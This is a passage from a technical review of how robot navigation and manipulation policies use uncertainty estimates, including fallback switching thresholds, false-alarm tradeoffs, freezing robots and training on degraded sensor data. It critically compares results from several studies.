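Flögel and colleagues trained the policies with one person and without added noise, then tested them with Gaussian noise added to the observations, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. They report normalised growth, which is the increase in uncertainty per unit of noise, divided by the uncertainty without noise. A growth of 2.00 over two units of noise therefore means the uncertainty rose to five times its noise-free value.

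| Uncertainty | Dropout: growth | Dropout: at noise 2 | Ensemble: growth | Ensemble: at noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, heading | 2.00 | 5.0× | 0.18 | 1.4× |
| Aleatoric, heading | 0.57 | 2.1× | 0.28 | 1.6× |
| Features | 1.84 | 4.7× | 0.11 | 1.2× |

With dropout, the uncertainty clearly responds to noise, and the heading uncertainty rose roughly in a straight line. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty hardly rose.

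Flögel and colleagues added the noise to raise aleatoric uncertainty, but with dropout, epistemic uncertainty rose 3.5 times as fast as aleatoric uncertainty. This is probably because the network was trained without noise, so noisy observations were unfamiliar. Flögel and colleagues still conclude that dropout can distinguish the sources of uncertainty better than the ensemble can, though they concede that the two kinds were correlated.

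This suits the switching rule, which doesn't use aleatoric uncertainty. But if a designer included noise in the training data to make the policy more robust, epistemic uncertainty might rise less when the robot's sensors were noisy, and the robot might no longer switch to the fallback policy.

### Collisions prevented

The next table shows the collisions the switch prevented as a share of those that occurred without it. The tests added observation noise, disturbed the robot's movements, made people move up to eight times as fast, or increased the number of people.

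| Test | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 100% | 79% |
| Action noise | 6% | 0% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |

The switch helped little against action noise, presumably because the noise also disturbs the fallback policy's commands. The result for observation noise is impressive, but there are several reasons to doubt it would carry over to a real robot.

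Flögel and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after studying how uncertainty responded to the same kinds of disturbance, and they acknowledge that the method needs such an analysis in advance. A fault the designer didn't analyse could leave the uncertainty just below the threshold. They also didn't test dropped observations. A missing reading might raise the uncertainty, as it did in the pedestrian study by Lütjens and colleagues, but a frozen reading might not.

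The fallback also had an advantage in this simulation, because the people moved according to ORCA too, with some social behaviour added. Its assumption that others help to avoid a collision was therefore largely true by design. The paper doesn't specify whether the fallback received the noisy positions or the true ones. If it received the true ones, the switch also replaced bad data with good data, which a robot with a faulty sensor can't do.

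It is also unclear how much the uncertainty contributed to preventing collisions. The ensemble prevented 79% of collisions under observation noise, although its epistemic heading uncertainty rose by only 36% and its feature uncertainty by 22%. Its thresholds may have happened to fall within this narrow range, or its uncertainty may have been above them most of the time, so that the robot switched whenever a person came close. Testing a robot that switched on distance and approach alone would have settled this, but Flögel and colleagues didn't do so. They also didn't report how often the robot switched or how much later it reached its goal.

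### False alarms and missed alarms

A switch can make two kinds of error. It can activate the fallback when the main controller would have navigated safely (a false alarm), or leave the main controller running when it goes on to cause a collision (a missed alarm). Lowering the switching threshold reduces missed alarms but adds false ones.

Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and 20 of them would end in a collision without the fallback. The model's standard deviation for the pedestrian's position averages 0.3 metres in the 980 harmless encounters and 0.6 metres in the 20 dangerous ones. Within each group, these values are normally distributed, with spreads of 0.1 and 0.2 metres respectively. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit because of the delay. The last two columns show the expected loss if a missed alarm counts as 100 or 1,000 units.

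| Threshold (m) | False alarms | Missed alarms | Loss at 100 per miss | Loss at 1,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 824 | 0.5 | 870 | 1,280 |
| 0.3 | 490 | 1.3 | 624 | 1,826 |
| 0.4 | 155 | 3.2 | 473 | 3,329 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 6.2 | 639 | 6,193 |

Of these thresholds, 0.4 is best if a collision is 100 times as bad as a delay, and 0.2 is best if it is 1,000 times as bad. At 0.2, the robot uses its fallback in 84% of encounters, so the designer might as well improve the fallback and use it all the time. Even at 0.4, only about one alarm in ten is correct, because dangerous encounters are rare.

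Switching is better than never switching if the false-alarm rate $f$ satisfies

$$f < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{dB}{C},$$

where $p$ is the share of dangerous encounters, $d$ the share of those that trigger an alarm, $B$ the loss that a correct alarm saves and $C$ the cost of a false one. With $p$ = 2%, $d$ = 84% and a saving of only 10 units, the limit is 17%. The threshold of 0.4, with a false-alarm rate of 16%, would then barely be worthwhile.

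*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of this kind for simulated robot arms that stop and start again when a monitor predicts failure. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%. The limit is so low because a missed failure only wasted time in these simulations. A robot that might injure someone can tolerate many more false alarms.

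The designer can also set the threshold from the permitted share of missed alarms. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adapts conformal prediction to do this. In a simple version, engineers record the model's uncertainty in 99 encounters with a fault and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest value. The monitor would then miss a new fault of the same kind at most 10% of the time. This doesn't limit false alarms. According to the paper, a monitor that always triggers would meet the safety condition but be useless.

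False alarms also accumulate over time. If the robot checks its uncertainty ten times a second and each check has an independent 1% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten seconds is 63%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) therefore limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole episode.

Uncertainty that hovers around the threshold can make the robot switch back and forth. The drone controller in *SWIFT-Nav* (2025) uses different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode, waits until the switching condition has held for several consecutive steps, and stays in each mode for a minimum time. But waiting can cause missed alarms. In an *AutoAgent0* (2026) driving simulation, a car hit a pedestrian because its uncertainty warning didn't last for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger braking.

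### The freezing robot problem

A cautious robot may also reject every available action. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied planners that classify every path forward as unsafe once a crowd gets complex enough. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, which they call the freezing robot problem.

Growing variance is one cause. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide has to pass between two pedestrians, each half a metre wide, whose centres are 3 metres apart. This leaves 0.95 metres on each side. If the planner adds a margin of 1.645 standard deviations around each pedestrian, the gap closes when the standard deviation reaches 0.58 metres. In the Kalman filter example, the variance of the pedestrian's position grew by 0.1 square metres per second without readings. The planner would therefore treat the gap as closed if the robot needed more than 3.3 seconds to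 reach it. If readings had already been missing for two seconds, the limit would drop to 1.3 seconds. In a dense crowd, these margins may close every gap.

More accurate predictions wouldn't solve the whole problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a planner that didn't account for cooperation could freeze even if it knew everyone's path exactly. People usually make room for someone walking towards them, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no room. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports that a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one with such a model.

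ORCA assumes cooperation, so the robot is less likely to freeze, but it may hit someone who doesn't cooperate. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in a crosswalk. The robot may stay there, because uncertainty caused by a dead camera won't fall below the threshold for resuming normal operation.

Slowing down when a policy is uncertain can greatly reduce progress with little benefit. *AutoAgent0* added an uncertainty monitor to a driving policy in the CARLA simulator. The monitor signaled for deceleration when the policy's scores for its candidate paths were too similar. The share of successful routes fell from 63.8% to 46.3%, while the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and other violations, hardly changed (66.7 to 67.6). These tests used unusual traffic scenes and no sensor faults. The monitor was also a baseline for comparison with the paper's own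 method, so its designers may have tuned it less carefully.

*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) warns that a robot that freezes in place can look safe if one counts only collisions. The paper compares robot controllers over 500 runs per condition. In an unfamiliar setting, one controller never reached its goal and averaged 4.9 collisions per run. The most successful controller reached its goal in 58% of runs but averaged 11.4 collisions.

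### Switching with imperfect lidar data

*DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) reports both collisions and lost progress. Its simulated robot drives through a hospital and estimates people's positions and speeds from lidar scans, so its data contain ordinary tracking errors. The switch uses a learned risk score instead of variance. After training the main policy, Feng and colleagues recorded 50,000 runs and trained a second network to predict whether the robot would collide within the next four seconds. The robot switches to a recovery policy when the score reaches 0.634 and returns to the main policy when the score falls to 0.317.

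They chose the upper threshold on recorded runs. It had to catch at least 90% of the dangerous cases, raise false alarms in at most 25% of the others, and give at least half a second of warning on average. Among the thresholds that qualified, they preferred those with fewer false alarms. The chosen threshold caught 90.0% of the dangerous cases, with a false-alarm rate of 1.14%. All methods then completed the same 90 test runs.

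| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy | 62 | 23 | 5 |
| Main policy with switch | 69 | 12 | 9 |
| ORCA alone | 25 | 59 | 6 |
| Nav2 MPPI, a standard planner | 32 | 3 | 55 |

The switch prevented 11 collisions and added four timeouts, which is a worthwhile tradeoff. But it prevented only about half of the collisions, even though the threshold had caught 90% of the dangerous cases in the recorded runs. The hospital was a new environment for the risk network, and some alarms may have come too late for the recovery policy to help. The standard planner had the fewest collisions but ran out of time in most runs.

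ORCA did badly here, though it worked well as a fallback in the study by Flögel and colleagues. It had to use estimated positions, and the animated pedestrians may have cooperated less. The two simulations differ in many ways, but the result supports the suspicion that ORCA's earlier success was partly due to favourable conditions.

Feng and colleagues also tested the role of variance more directly. Their main policy steers by a map that marks where people might be in the next four seconds, and the marked areas grow with the variance of the position estimates. They trained another policy with areas widened by a fixed amount, matching the largest variance the first map allowed. This second policy collided in 45.6% of runs, compared with 25.6% for the main policy. This suggests that being cautious where variance is high works better than being cautious everywhere. However, the main policy also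 drove more slowly, averaging 0.117 m/s in successful runs compared with 0.157 m/s, so lower speed may explain part of the difference.

In *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026) simulated a small racing car overtaking a slower one, with lidar scans that were noisy and 200 milliseconds late. In 30% of cases, the software dropped the new scan and sent the previous one again, which is a silent fault. They also inserted false readings of obstacles 10 centimetres away. As these became more frequent, a planner that rejected every path that looked blocked failed mainly by running out of time or getting too close to the other car. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel explain that false obstacles made the planner overly cautious and that old scans could keep it cautious for longer. A learned blend of two simple controllers performed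 better, but neither method used variance.

A fallback that relies on the failed sensor may be no better than the main controller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the decision to continue and the fallback. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe a separate safety layer that brakes when the main driving network misses an obstacle. This layer doesn't depend on the network's uncertainty because it finds obstacles with a simple geometric method, which has a provable detection range. But the network and the safety layer both use lidar, and the proof assumes that the sensors work. If the lidar repeated an old scan, the safety layer could miss a pedestrian who had just stepped onto the road. A bumper switch would still work, but it would detect the pedestrian only on impact.

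## Policies trained to respond to degraded input

Variance penalties and switching thresholds both require engineers to set a number by hand. Engineers can instead train the policy in simulation with noisy and missing observations, where it runs into things it failed to detect and learns from the losses how cautious to be. The policy can receive an uncertainty signal as an extra input or use only the degraded observations.

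The signal's value depends on what the policy would do without it. Suppose the delivery robot's sensor reports an empty path. In 80% of such cases, the sensor works and the path is empty. In the other 20%, the sensor is faulty, and one in ten of these faulty cases has a pedestrian ahead. Driving fast saves 1 unit of time if there is no collision, while driving slowly saves no time but always avoids a collision.

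| Loss from a collision | Best policy without a fault signal | Average gain | Best policy with a fault signal | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Always fast | 0.4 | Fast unless the sensor has a fault | 0.8 |
| 100 | Always slow | 0 | Fast unless the sensor has a fault | 0.8 |

The signal makes the robot safer in the first row and faster in the second. In theory it can't do harm, because a policy could ignore it, but training may not find the best policy. The signal adds nothing if the policy can already detect the fault from its other inputs.

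### Driving with invisible cars

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze et al., 2025) tested a signal of perceptual uncertainty in the CARLA simulator. A car must drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible without a collision, and it can only accelerate or brake. Two cars ahead of it keep slowing down. The policy receives a coarse overhead map of the other cars and six numbers, including its own car's speed.

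To simulate perception errors, the researchers deleted cars from the map: the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all of them. In the mixed condition, the map switched at random between these faults and a correct view, with each state lasting 50 to 400 time steps. They trained one policy on correct maps, one on mixed faults, and one on mixed faults with a code identifying the current fault. This code was always right, so it gave the policy more information than a real variance estimate could.

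The table shows how many of 60 test runs each policy finished.

| Test condition | Trained on correct maps | Trained on faults, no code | Trained on faults, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Nearest car ahead invisible | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Both cars ahead invisible | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| All cars invisible | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Mixed faults | 0% | 58% | 33% |

The policy trained on correct maps always collided when a car ahead was invisible, typically after about 44 metres. Training on faults helped a lot in the mixed condition. The policy without the code braked more often and kept an average of 38 metres behind the car in front, compared with 23 metres for the policy trained on correct maps.

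With the code, the car drove about a third faster than without it and kept a distance of 29 metres, but its completion rate was 25 percentage points lower. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent generally accomplishes its task faster while accounting for risks. Their completion rates don't support the claim about risks. In a sample run, the car responded sensibly to the code, closing the gap when the code indicated a correct map and slowly falling back when cars ahead were invisible, but the code didn't make its driving safer overall.

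The informed policy could have matched the other one by ignoring the code, so training must have caused the problem. Its average reward under mixed faults was 16% lower, so it did not trade completed runs for a higher reward. The comparison uses one selected policy per condition. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from one training run to the next, so repeating the training several times might have given a different result.

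The reward may also have encouraged haste. Each metre of progress earned 3 to 5 points, and a collision cost 50, the equivalent of 10 to 17 metres. (A collision also ended the run and forfeited a bonus of 100.)

A signal can also be redundant when the input already reveals the fault, as in the condition with all cars invisible. There were always other cars on this road, so a completely empty map was a sign of a fault. Without the code, the car covered only 46 metres in almost the full time allowed, so it must have spent most runs waiting. With the code, it covered 80 metres and still never finished.

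### Legged robots and unreliable terrain readings

A walking robot can still sense the ground through its legs when its cameras fail. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, used this to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In simulation, a teacher policy first learns to walk with exact knowledge of the terrain, friction and contact forces. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher's actions from noisy terrain heights and the state of the robot's joints.

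The student policy combines these inputs in a recurrent network, where a gate controls how much of the terrain data enters the belief. According to *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), a student report that compares several such controllers, the robot learns to adjust how much it relies on perception based on its inputs, so engineers don't have to write a rule for when to distrust the cameras.

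A student policy can learn to discount bad readings without learning to walk carefully. Its teacher always knows where the ground is and walks confidently, and the student copies that confidence even when noise hides the terrain ahead. Brunner, Miki and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, identified this flaw and added a belief variance estimate and a final round of reinforcement learning to the method. The estimate combines a learned variance with the disagreement of an ensemble run with dropout. In the final round, the student practises with noisy readings on terrain that includes pits and can develop its own behaviour.

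To test whether the variance mattered, they trained a second policy with the same architecture, imitation and reinforcement learning, but without uncertainty estimates. Both policies then had to cross flat ground with a noisy region in the middle, 20 times per noise level. The policy with the variance stopped entering the region at lower noise levels than the other one. It also slowed down, took smaller steps or walked around the region. Without the final round of training, the variance did not produce this behaviour.

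This is one of the few direct tests of variance as a policy input. The variance clearly changed the robot's actions, but the test doesn't show that it made them safer. The ground was flat, so every refusal to walk was unnecessary, and a robot that always refused would get a perfect score for risk aversion. The noise also stayed within the range used in training.

The tests on a real ANYmal are better evidence of a benefit, although they had no comparison policy and no reported success rates. Brunner and colleagues put the robot on a box whose edges its cameras couldn't see, and it didn't step off when commanded to. When they taped over the front depth camera, it didn't walk forward until the side cameras had seen the area.

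A simulated pit shows why the variance can be necessary. The robot couldn't see into the pit, and its network predicted flat ground there, whether or not it also estimated uncertainty. The predicted terrain looked safe, and only the variance showed that it was a guess. The robot currently stops at such areas, but Brunner and colleagues want future versions to turn and look at them.

### Uncertain surroundings, random actions

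*Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes a less direct way to make a policy careful. A wheeled robot uses a flat lidar to measure distances in 180 directions. A recurrent network predicts the next scan and outputs an uncertainty for each direction. The policy receives both the prediction and the uncertainties, and the uncertainties also determine how randomly the policy acts.

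As in the study by Flögel and colleagues, the policy draws each training action from a bell-shaped distribution, but here a fixed formula sets the spread:

$$\bar{\sigma}_a = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\bar{\sigma}_i\,(2-\bar{o}_i).$$

Here, $\bar{\sigma}_i$ is the uncertainty in direction $i$ and $\bar{o}_i$ is the measured distance, both scaled between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of directions. Uncertainty about a very close object counts twice as much as uncertainty about one at maximum range. The software then rescales the result to the permitted range of spreads.

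A robot with unsteady steering has to leave more room. Suppose it must turn left at 0.2 radians per second or more to clear an obstacle. If its commands vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, aiming for 0.28 clears the obstacle 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it has to aim for 0.53 to achieve the same success rate. The policy learns to shift its aim because it would otherwise collide during training.

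The training also rewards a small spread towards the end. The policy can't reduce the spread directly, so it learns to go where the scan is easier to predict. In a corridor with uncertain obstacles, the robot kept away from them even though this took it off the direct route.

In a test with three settings, the policy became more cautious as the uncertainty signal grew. Without the signal, the robot drove as if an oncoming obstacle would give way, braked too late and was hit. With the normal signal it moved aside, and with a doubled signal it moved further aside. But in a narrow corridor without moving obstacles, the robot was quickest without the signal. With the normal signal it hesitated and then went through, and with the doubled signal it never entered.

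Fan and colleagues also tested a fault that was not included in training. They put 20 robots in a square 12 units wide and narrowed the lidar's working view from 180 degrees to 150, 120, 90 or 60. At every setting, the uncertainty-aware policy reached its goal more often and collided less often than a policy that ignored uncertainty, and the gap grew as the view shrank. At 60 degrees, the uncertainty-aware policy also got stuck more often.

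The uncertainty signal helped with an unfamiliar fault, but this fault was relatively easy to notice. The software replaced the missing distances with a small constant such as 0.1, which looks like a wall right next to the robot, and the formula gives the most weight to uncertainty at short distances. If the broken part of the lidar had reported open space instead, the same policy might have driven into that area. Neither policy had trained with a narrowed view, so it is unclear whether the signal would still have helped if both had.

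### Following directions with noisy images

Uncertainty can also be part of a map. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation*, developed an agent that follows written directions through 3D scans of real buildings, such as "straight towards the windows". At each stop, it builds a model of its surroundings from thousands of small coloured blobs. It attaches three uncertainties to each blob:

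- geometric uncertainty, about the blob's position and size
- semantic uncertainty, about what kind of object it belongs to
- appearance uncertainty, based on how much the picture would change if the blob changed slightly

A transformer network receives the blobs with these values and picks the next stop. Calculating the uncertainties takes 0.3 of the 3.5 seconds the agent needs per step.

The researchers then added noise to the colour images and measured how often the agent reached its goal in buildings it hadn't trained on.

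| Image noise | Geometric and semantic uncertainty | Appearance uncertainty | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| 10% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| 20% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 75.9% | 76.8% | 78.0% |

Noise lowered the full agent's success rate by only a fraction of a percentage point, but every version in this test used some form of uncertainty. Gao and colleagues didn't test noise on an agent with the same map and no uncertainty, which reached its goal in 76.2% of runs on clean images. If noise had affected that agent just as little, the full agent's robustness would come from the map rather than from its use of uncertainty.

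One reason to suspect this is that the researchers simplify the calculation of appearance uncertainty by omitting a term that depends on the difference between the real image and the map's reproduction of it. They justify this by showing that the two are nearly identical on clean images. Noise increases the difference, so the approximation gets worse when the uncertainty should rise. The researchers also don't report whether any of the three uncertainties rose under noise.

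The uncertainty values improved navigation on clean images, including for three older agents that received them as an extra picture. The older agents' success rates rose by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The picture may have helped partly by showing where surfaces and edges are, which is useful even to an agent with perfect cameras.

### Planning with a filter

A policy that reacts only to the latest observation can't average out noise. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State-Action Gaussian-POMDPs* (McAllister and Rasmussen, 2017) studies this problem with a simulated cart that must swing up a pole and balance it by moving back and forth. A cheap camera measures the pole's angle with a typical error of 1.7 degrees.

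Balancing the pole requires strong reactions to small tilts, and these reactions also amplify sensor noise. If the policy pushes with 80 newtons per radian of tilt, a sensor error of 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) causes a false push of 2.4 newtons, out of a maximum of 10. This push moves the cart and disturbs the pole.

McAllister and Rasmussen extended PILCO, an algorithm that learns a probabilistic model of the system and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. They added a filter similar to a Kalman filter. More importantly, they included the filter in the predictions used for training, so the policy is trained for the cleaner input it will get.

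They compared this with using no filter and with adding a filter only after training, giving all methods the same data and the same learned model. Over 100 runs each, the policy trained with the filter had the lowest cost, and adding a filter afterwards was better than having none. The policy trained with the filter pushes with 82 newtons per radian of tilt, and the other two with 39. Accounting for uncertainty made the policy respond more strongly, because it no longer had to limit its response to avoid amplifying the noise.

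The variance affects how much weight the filter gives each observation, but the policy acts only on the mean. McAllister and Rasmussen suggest that a policy with access to the variance could act more cautiously when the variance is high, but they leave this to future work. They also note that their method assumes a fixed level of noise and doesn't cover a camera whose view is sometimes blocked.

### Remembering what was there between frames

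*On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) compares two kinds of learned simulator when images are blocked or missing. Agents use these simulators to practise and to keep track of the world. Unlike the standard recurrent state-space model, the proposed replacement can revise its estimates of past states during training. It performs Kalman updates on a learned internal state.

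If someone holding a box tells you that it contains a hamster, and then a cat jumps out, the obvious conclusion is that the person lied. But a model that can't change its earlier belief has to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. It therefore overestimates aleatoric uncertainty, because it learns that the world is more random than it is.

Missing frames make this worse. If a pedestrian appears 60 centimetres from the predicted position after six missing frames, they probably drifted about 10 centimetres per frame, but the standard model has to attribute the whole 60 centimetres to the last frame.

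In the tests, simulated robots learned tasks such as running or catching a ball in a cup. They received only one image in every four to eight, and a flag marked the missing ones. Agents with the Kalman model earned significantly more reward, especially when random disturbances also affected their movements. The model did equally well whether it used the flag to skip its update or received it as an ordinary input. It also did better than the alternatives when moving discs or walls hid parts of the image.

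Both models were trained on the same faults and represent uncertainty, so the comparison shows the value of a better belief but not whether a policy should receive the variance. The agents act on a random sample from the belief, so high variance makes their actions more erratic but doesn't directly make them more careful. The tests didn't include gaps longer than those in training.

A more accurate variance did not always improve performance. On ordinary tasks with little randomness, the Kalman model did worse than the standard one until Becker and Neumann added Monte Carlo dropout to represent epistemic uncertainty. They suspect that the standard model's overestimate of randomness had kept its predictions from being overconfident.

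### A Kalman filter inside the policy

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024) provide the most careful comparison of learned memories, in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. They built a Kalman filter into the policy network as a layer and trained the whole network to maximise reward. At each step, the layer outputs an internal measurement and an estimate of that measurement's noise, which sets the measurement's weight. They compared this layer with several common kinds of memory, including a transformer, under the same training procedure. Most of the networks were within 10% of each other in size.

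One test closely resembles deciding whether to take another observation. The agent sees noisy numbers with an unknown average and must decide whether that average is above or below zero. It can ask for another number at any time, usually for a small penalty. The standard deviation of the noise was between 0 and 2 in training and between 2 and 3 in the test on unfamiliar noise.

The agent with the Kalman layer sampled more numbers before deciding when the noise was higher or the average was close to zero. It received more reward than the other agents with memory, under both familiar and unfamiliar noise. Those agents tended to decide too early.

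Adding the Kalman layer to a plain state-space network significantly improved its performance on nine simulated movement tasks with noisy observations, while the other modifications did not. The advantage varied between tasks, and in two of them a transformer performed better as noise increased. The agents were trained and tested under the same noise.

Luis and colleagues also tried giving the rest of the policy the layer's variance along with its mean. This did worse than giving it the mean alone across several noisy movement tasks, so they left the variance out.

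An agent can know when to ask for more numbers without receiving a variance, because a filter's mean can already reflect how much evidence there is. Suppose that a simple filter starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the numbers average 0.5. After $n$ numbers with noise variance $r$, the estimate is $0.5n/(n+r)$. An agent that looks only at this estimate and decides once it reaches 0.4 needs 4 numbers if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 36 if it has a standard deviation of 3.

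An explicit variance could still be useful for unfamiliar noise. Luis and colleagues trained a reference agent that received the exact mean and standard deviation of its belief at every step. The Kalman agent performed as well as the reference agent on familiar noise but not on unfamiliar noise. The calculation behind the reference agent's standard deviation remained valid at higher noise levels, whereas the Kalman layer had to learn its noise estimates from training data. These tests didn't include frozen readings, and a layer that has learned to recognise noisy readings might give a frozen one full weight.

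## Experiments with robot arms and physical robots

Besides slowing down, an uncertain robot arm can measure again, push less hard, or leave the task to another controller. Three studies from 2026 tested these responses, almost entirely in simulation. Experiments on physical robots are smaller, but they include processing delays and sensor faults that simulations usually leave out.

### Separate responses to noise and to a heavier object

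*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses separate signals and responses for sensor noise and for unexpectedly heavy objects, because better readings help an arm that misses a cube due to noise but not one that drops a cube because of its weight. The method was tested on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to lift a cube, with 1,000 runs per controller and condition.

Their aleatoric signal measures how unusual the current observation is. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations from the usual mean. If a joint angle averages 1.0 radians with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reading of 1.6 scores 3. With many quantities, the signal also accounts for how they vary together. When the signal exceeds the 95th percentile for normal observations, the controller replaces the observation with an average of five readings.

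The epistemic signal is the difference between how the observation actually changes after each command and the average change predicted by five networks. The networks were trained on noisy inputs paired with the true changes, so sensor noise alone should hardly raise the signal. When the signal is high, the controller weakens its commands by 30%, much as the cautious control formula shrinks a command whose effect is uncertain.

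These labels are unusual because many researchers would treat an unfamiliar observation as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and because the epistemic signal here is a prediction error rather than disagreement between networks.

The faults were random noise in the joint angles, joint speeds and cube position; a cube of twice the normal mass; or both. The table shows how often the arm lifted the cube.

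| Controller | No fault | Sensor noise | Double mass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always averages five readings | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Always weakens commands | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Does both if either signal is high | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Matches the response to the signal | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

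Under sensor noise, the matched controller reached 94.2%. Its advantage looks largest against the original policy, which has no protection and reached 63.8%. A closer comparison is the controller that receives the same two signals but doesn't distinguish between them, which reached 80.6%. That controller weakened its commands whenever the readings were noisy, which does nothing about the noise.

Most of the gain over the original policy came from better readings. Constantly averaging five readings, without any uncertainty signal, raised success from 63.8% to 89.2%. These readings would be harder to get on a real arm. The simulator generates all five at the same instant from the cube's true position, whereas a physical sensor would need time to take them while the arm moves. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a Kalman filter could replace the averaging, but it can run continuously and doesn't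 need a trigger.

The simulated averaging may also make the controller that always averages look worse than it would on a real robot. As published, the formula adds sensor noise to the true state and then averages, so it would make a perfect reading slightly less accurate. This may be why constant averaging reduced success when the readings were accurate. A physical robot that averaged five accurate readings would take longer to act but would not lose accuracy.

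Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.048 between the two signals, but they calculated it from 21,324 detections in videos of pedestrians, not from the arm. In the videos, the signals helped to choose between larger and smaller detection networks. A correlation near zero doesn't show that either signal measures what its name suggests, since two unrelated sets of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

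The arm itself provides better evidence that the signals respond to different faults. Under sensor noise, the aleatoric signal exceeded its threshold on 85.2% of time steps and the epistemic signal on 1.8%. With the heavy cube, the figures were 6.1% and 12.4%. The 12.4% figure is low because the extra mass matters only while the arm grips or holds the cube.

The tests didn't include a frozen joint sensor, which would probably trigger the wrong response. Its reading looks ordinary, so the aleatoric signal would stay low. But the networks would predict movement where the sensor shows none, which would raise the epistemic signal. The arm would then weaken its commands when it needed a new reading.

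When Kumar and colleagues set the epistemic threshold from recorded data, the signal exceeded it on more than 98% of steps in normal operation, because prediction errors were five to ten times larger once the controller was running. A 300-step test run with the controller switched on gave a usable threshold.

### Fifteen networks and a vial

Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, used disagreement among neural networks to decide when a laboratory robot should stop relying on what it has learned. A simulated arm had to lift a vial or beaker, move one between instruments, or insert a vial into a rack. Up to 15 recurrent networks learned each task by imitation. Software turned ten human demonstrations into 4,000 variations, and each network trained on a random quarter of them.

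The arm follows the average of the networks' commands. A slower, rule-based controller takes over when the variance stays high for more than two of the seven command components. The limit for "high" is the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the variances in successful runs. Each component's variance has to exceed the limit in about eight of the last ten steps, so at 50 commands a second the switch takes at least 0.16 seconds.

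Jones and colleagues ran 300 simulated episodes per setting. They varied the starting and target positions but introduced no sensor faults. The table shows success rates with one or ten networks.

| Task | One network | Ten networks | Ten with switch, 90% limit | Ten with switch, 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 75.7% | 93.0% | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| Move between instruments | 67.7% | 69.0% | 96.3% | 86.4% |
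| Insert into rack | 21.3% | 55.0% | 67.3% | 58.0% |

The switch clearly helped in the second and third tasks, but the uncertainty may not explain all of the improvement. Jones and colleagues don't give a success rate for the rule-based controller alone. If it succeeds nearly every time, switching at random moments might also have helped. The insertion results are consistent with this, because the limit that triggered the switch most readily worked best for every ensemble size.

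The method assumes that the networks disagree more when they are more wrong, and Jones and colleagues expect variance to grow in proportion to squared error. Simple algebra shows why this need not be true. If $a_m$ is the command from network $m$, $\bar a$ the average of all $M$ commands and $a^*$ the right command, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(a_m-a^*)^2 = (\bar a-a^*)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(a_m-\bar a)^2.$$

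The last term is the disagreement. The arm follows $\bar a$, so its squared error is $(\bar a-a^*)^2$, which can be large or small for any level of disagreement. If three networks aim 1, 2 and 3 millimetres to the left of the target, their variance is 0.67 and the arm misses by 2 millimetres. If they aim 9, 10 and 11 millimetres to the left, the variance is still 0.67, but the arm misses by 10 millimetres. The networks could plausibly share an error like this because all their training data derives from the same ten demonstrations.

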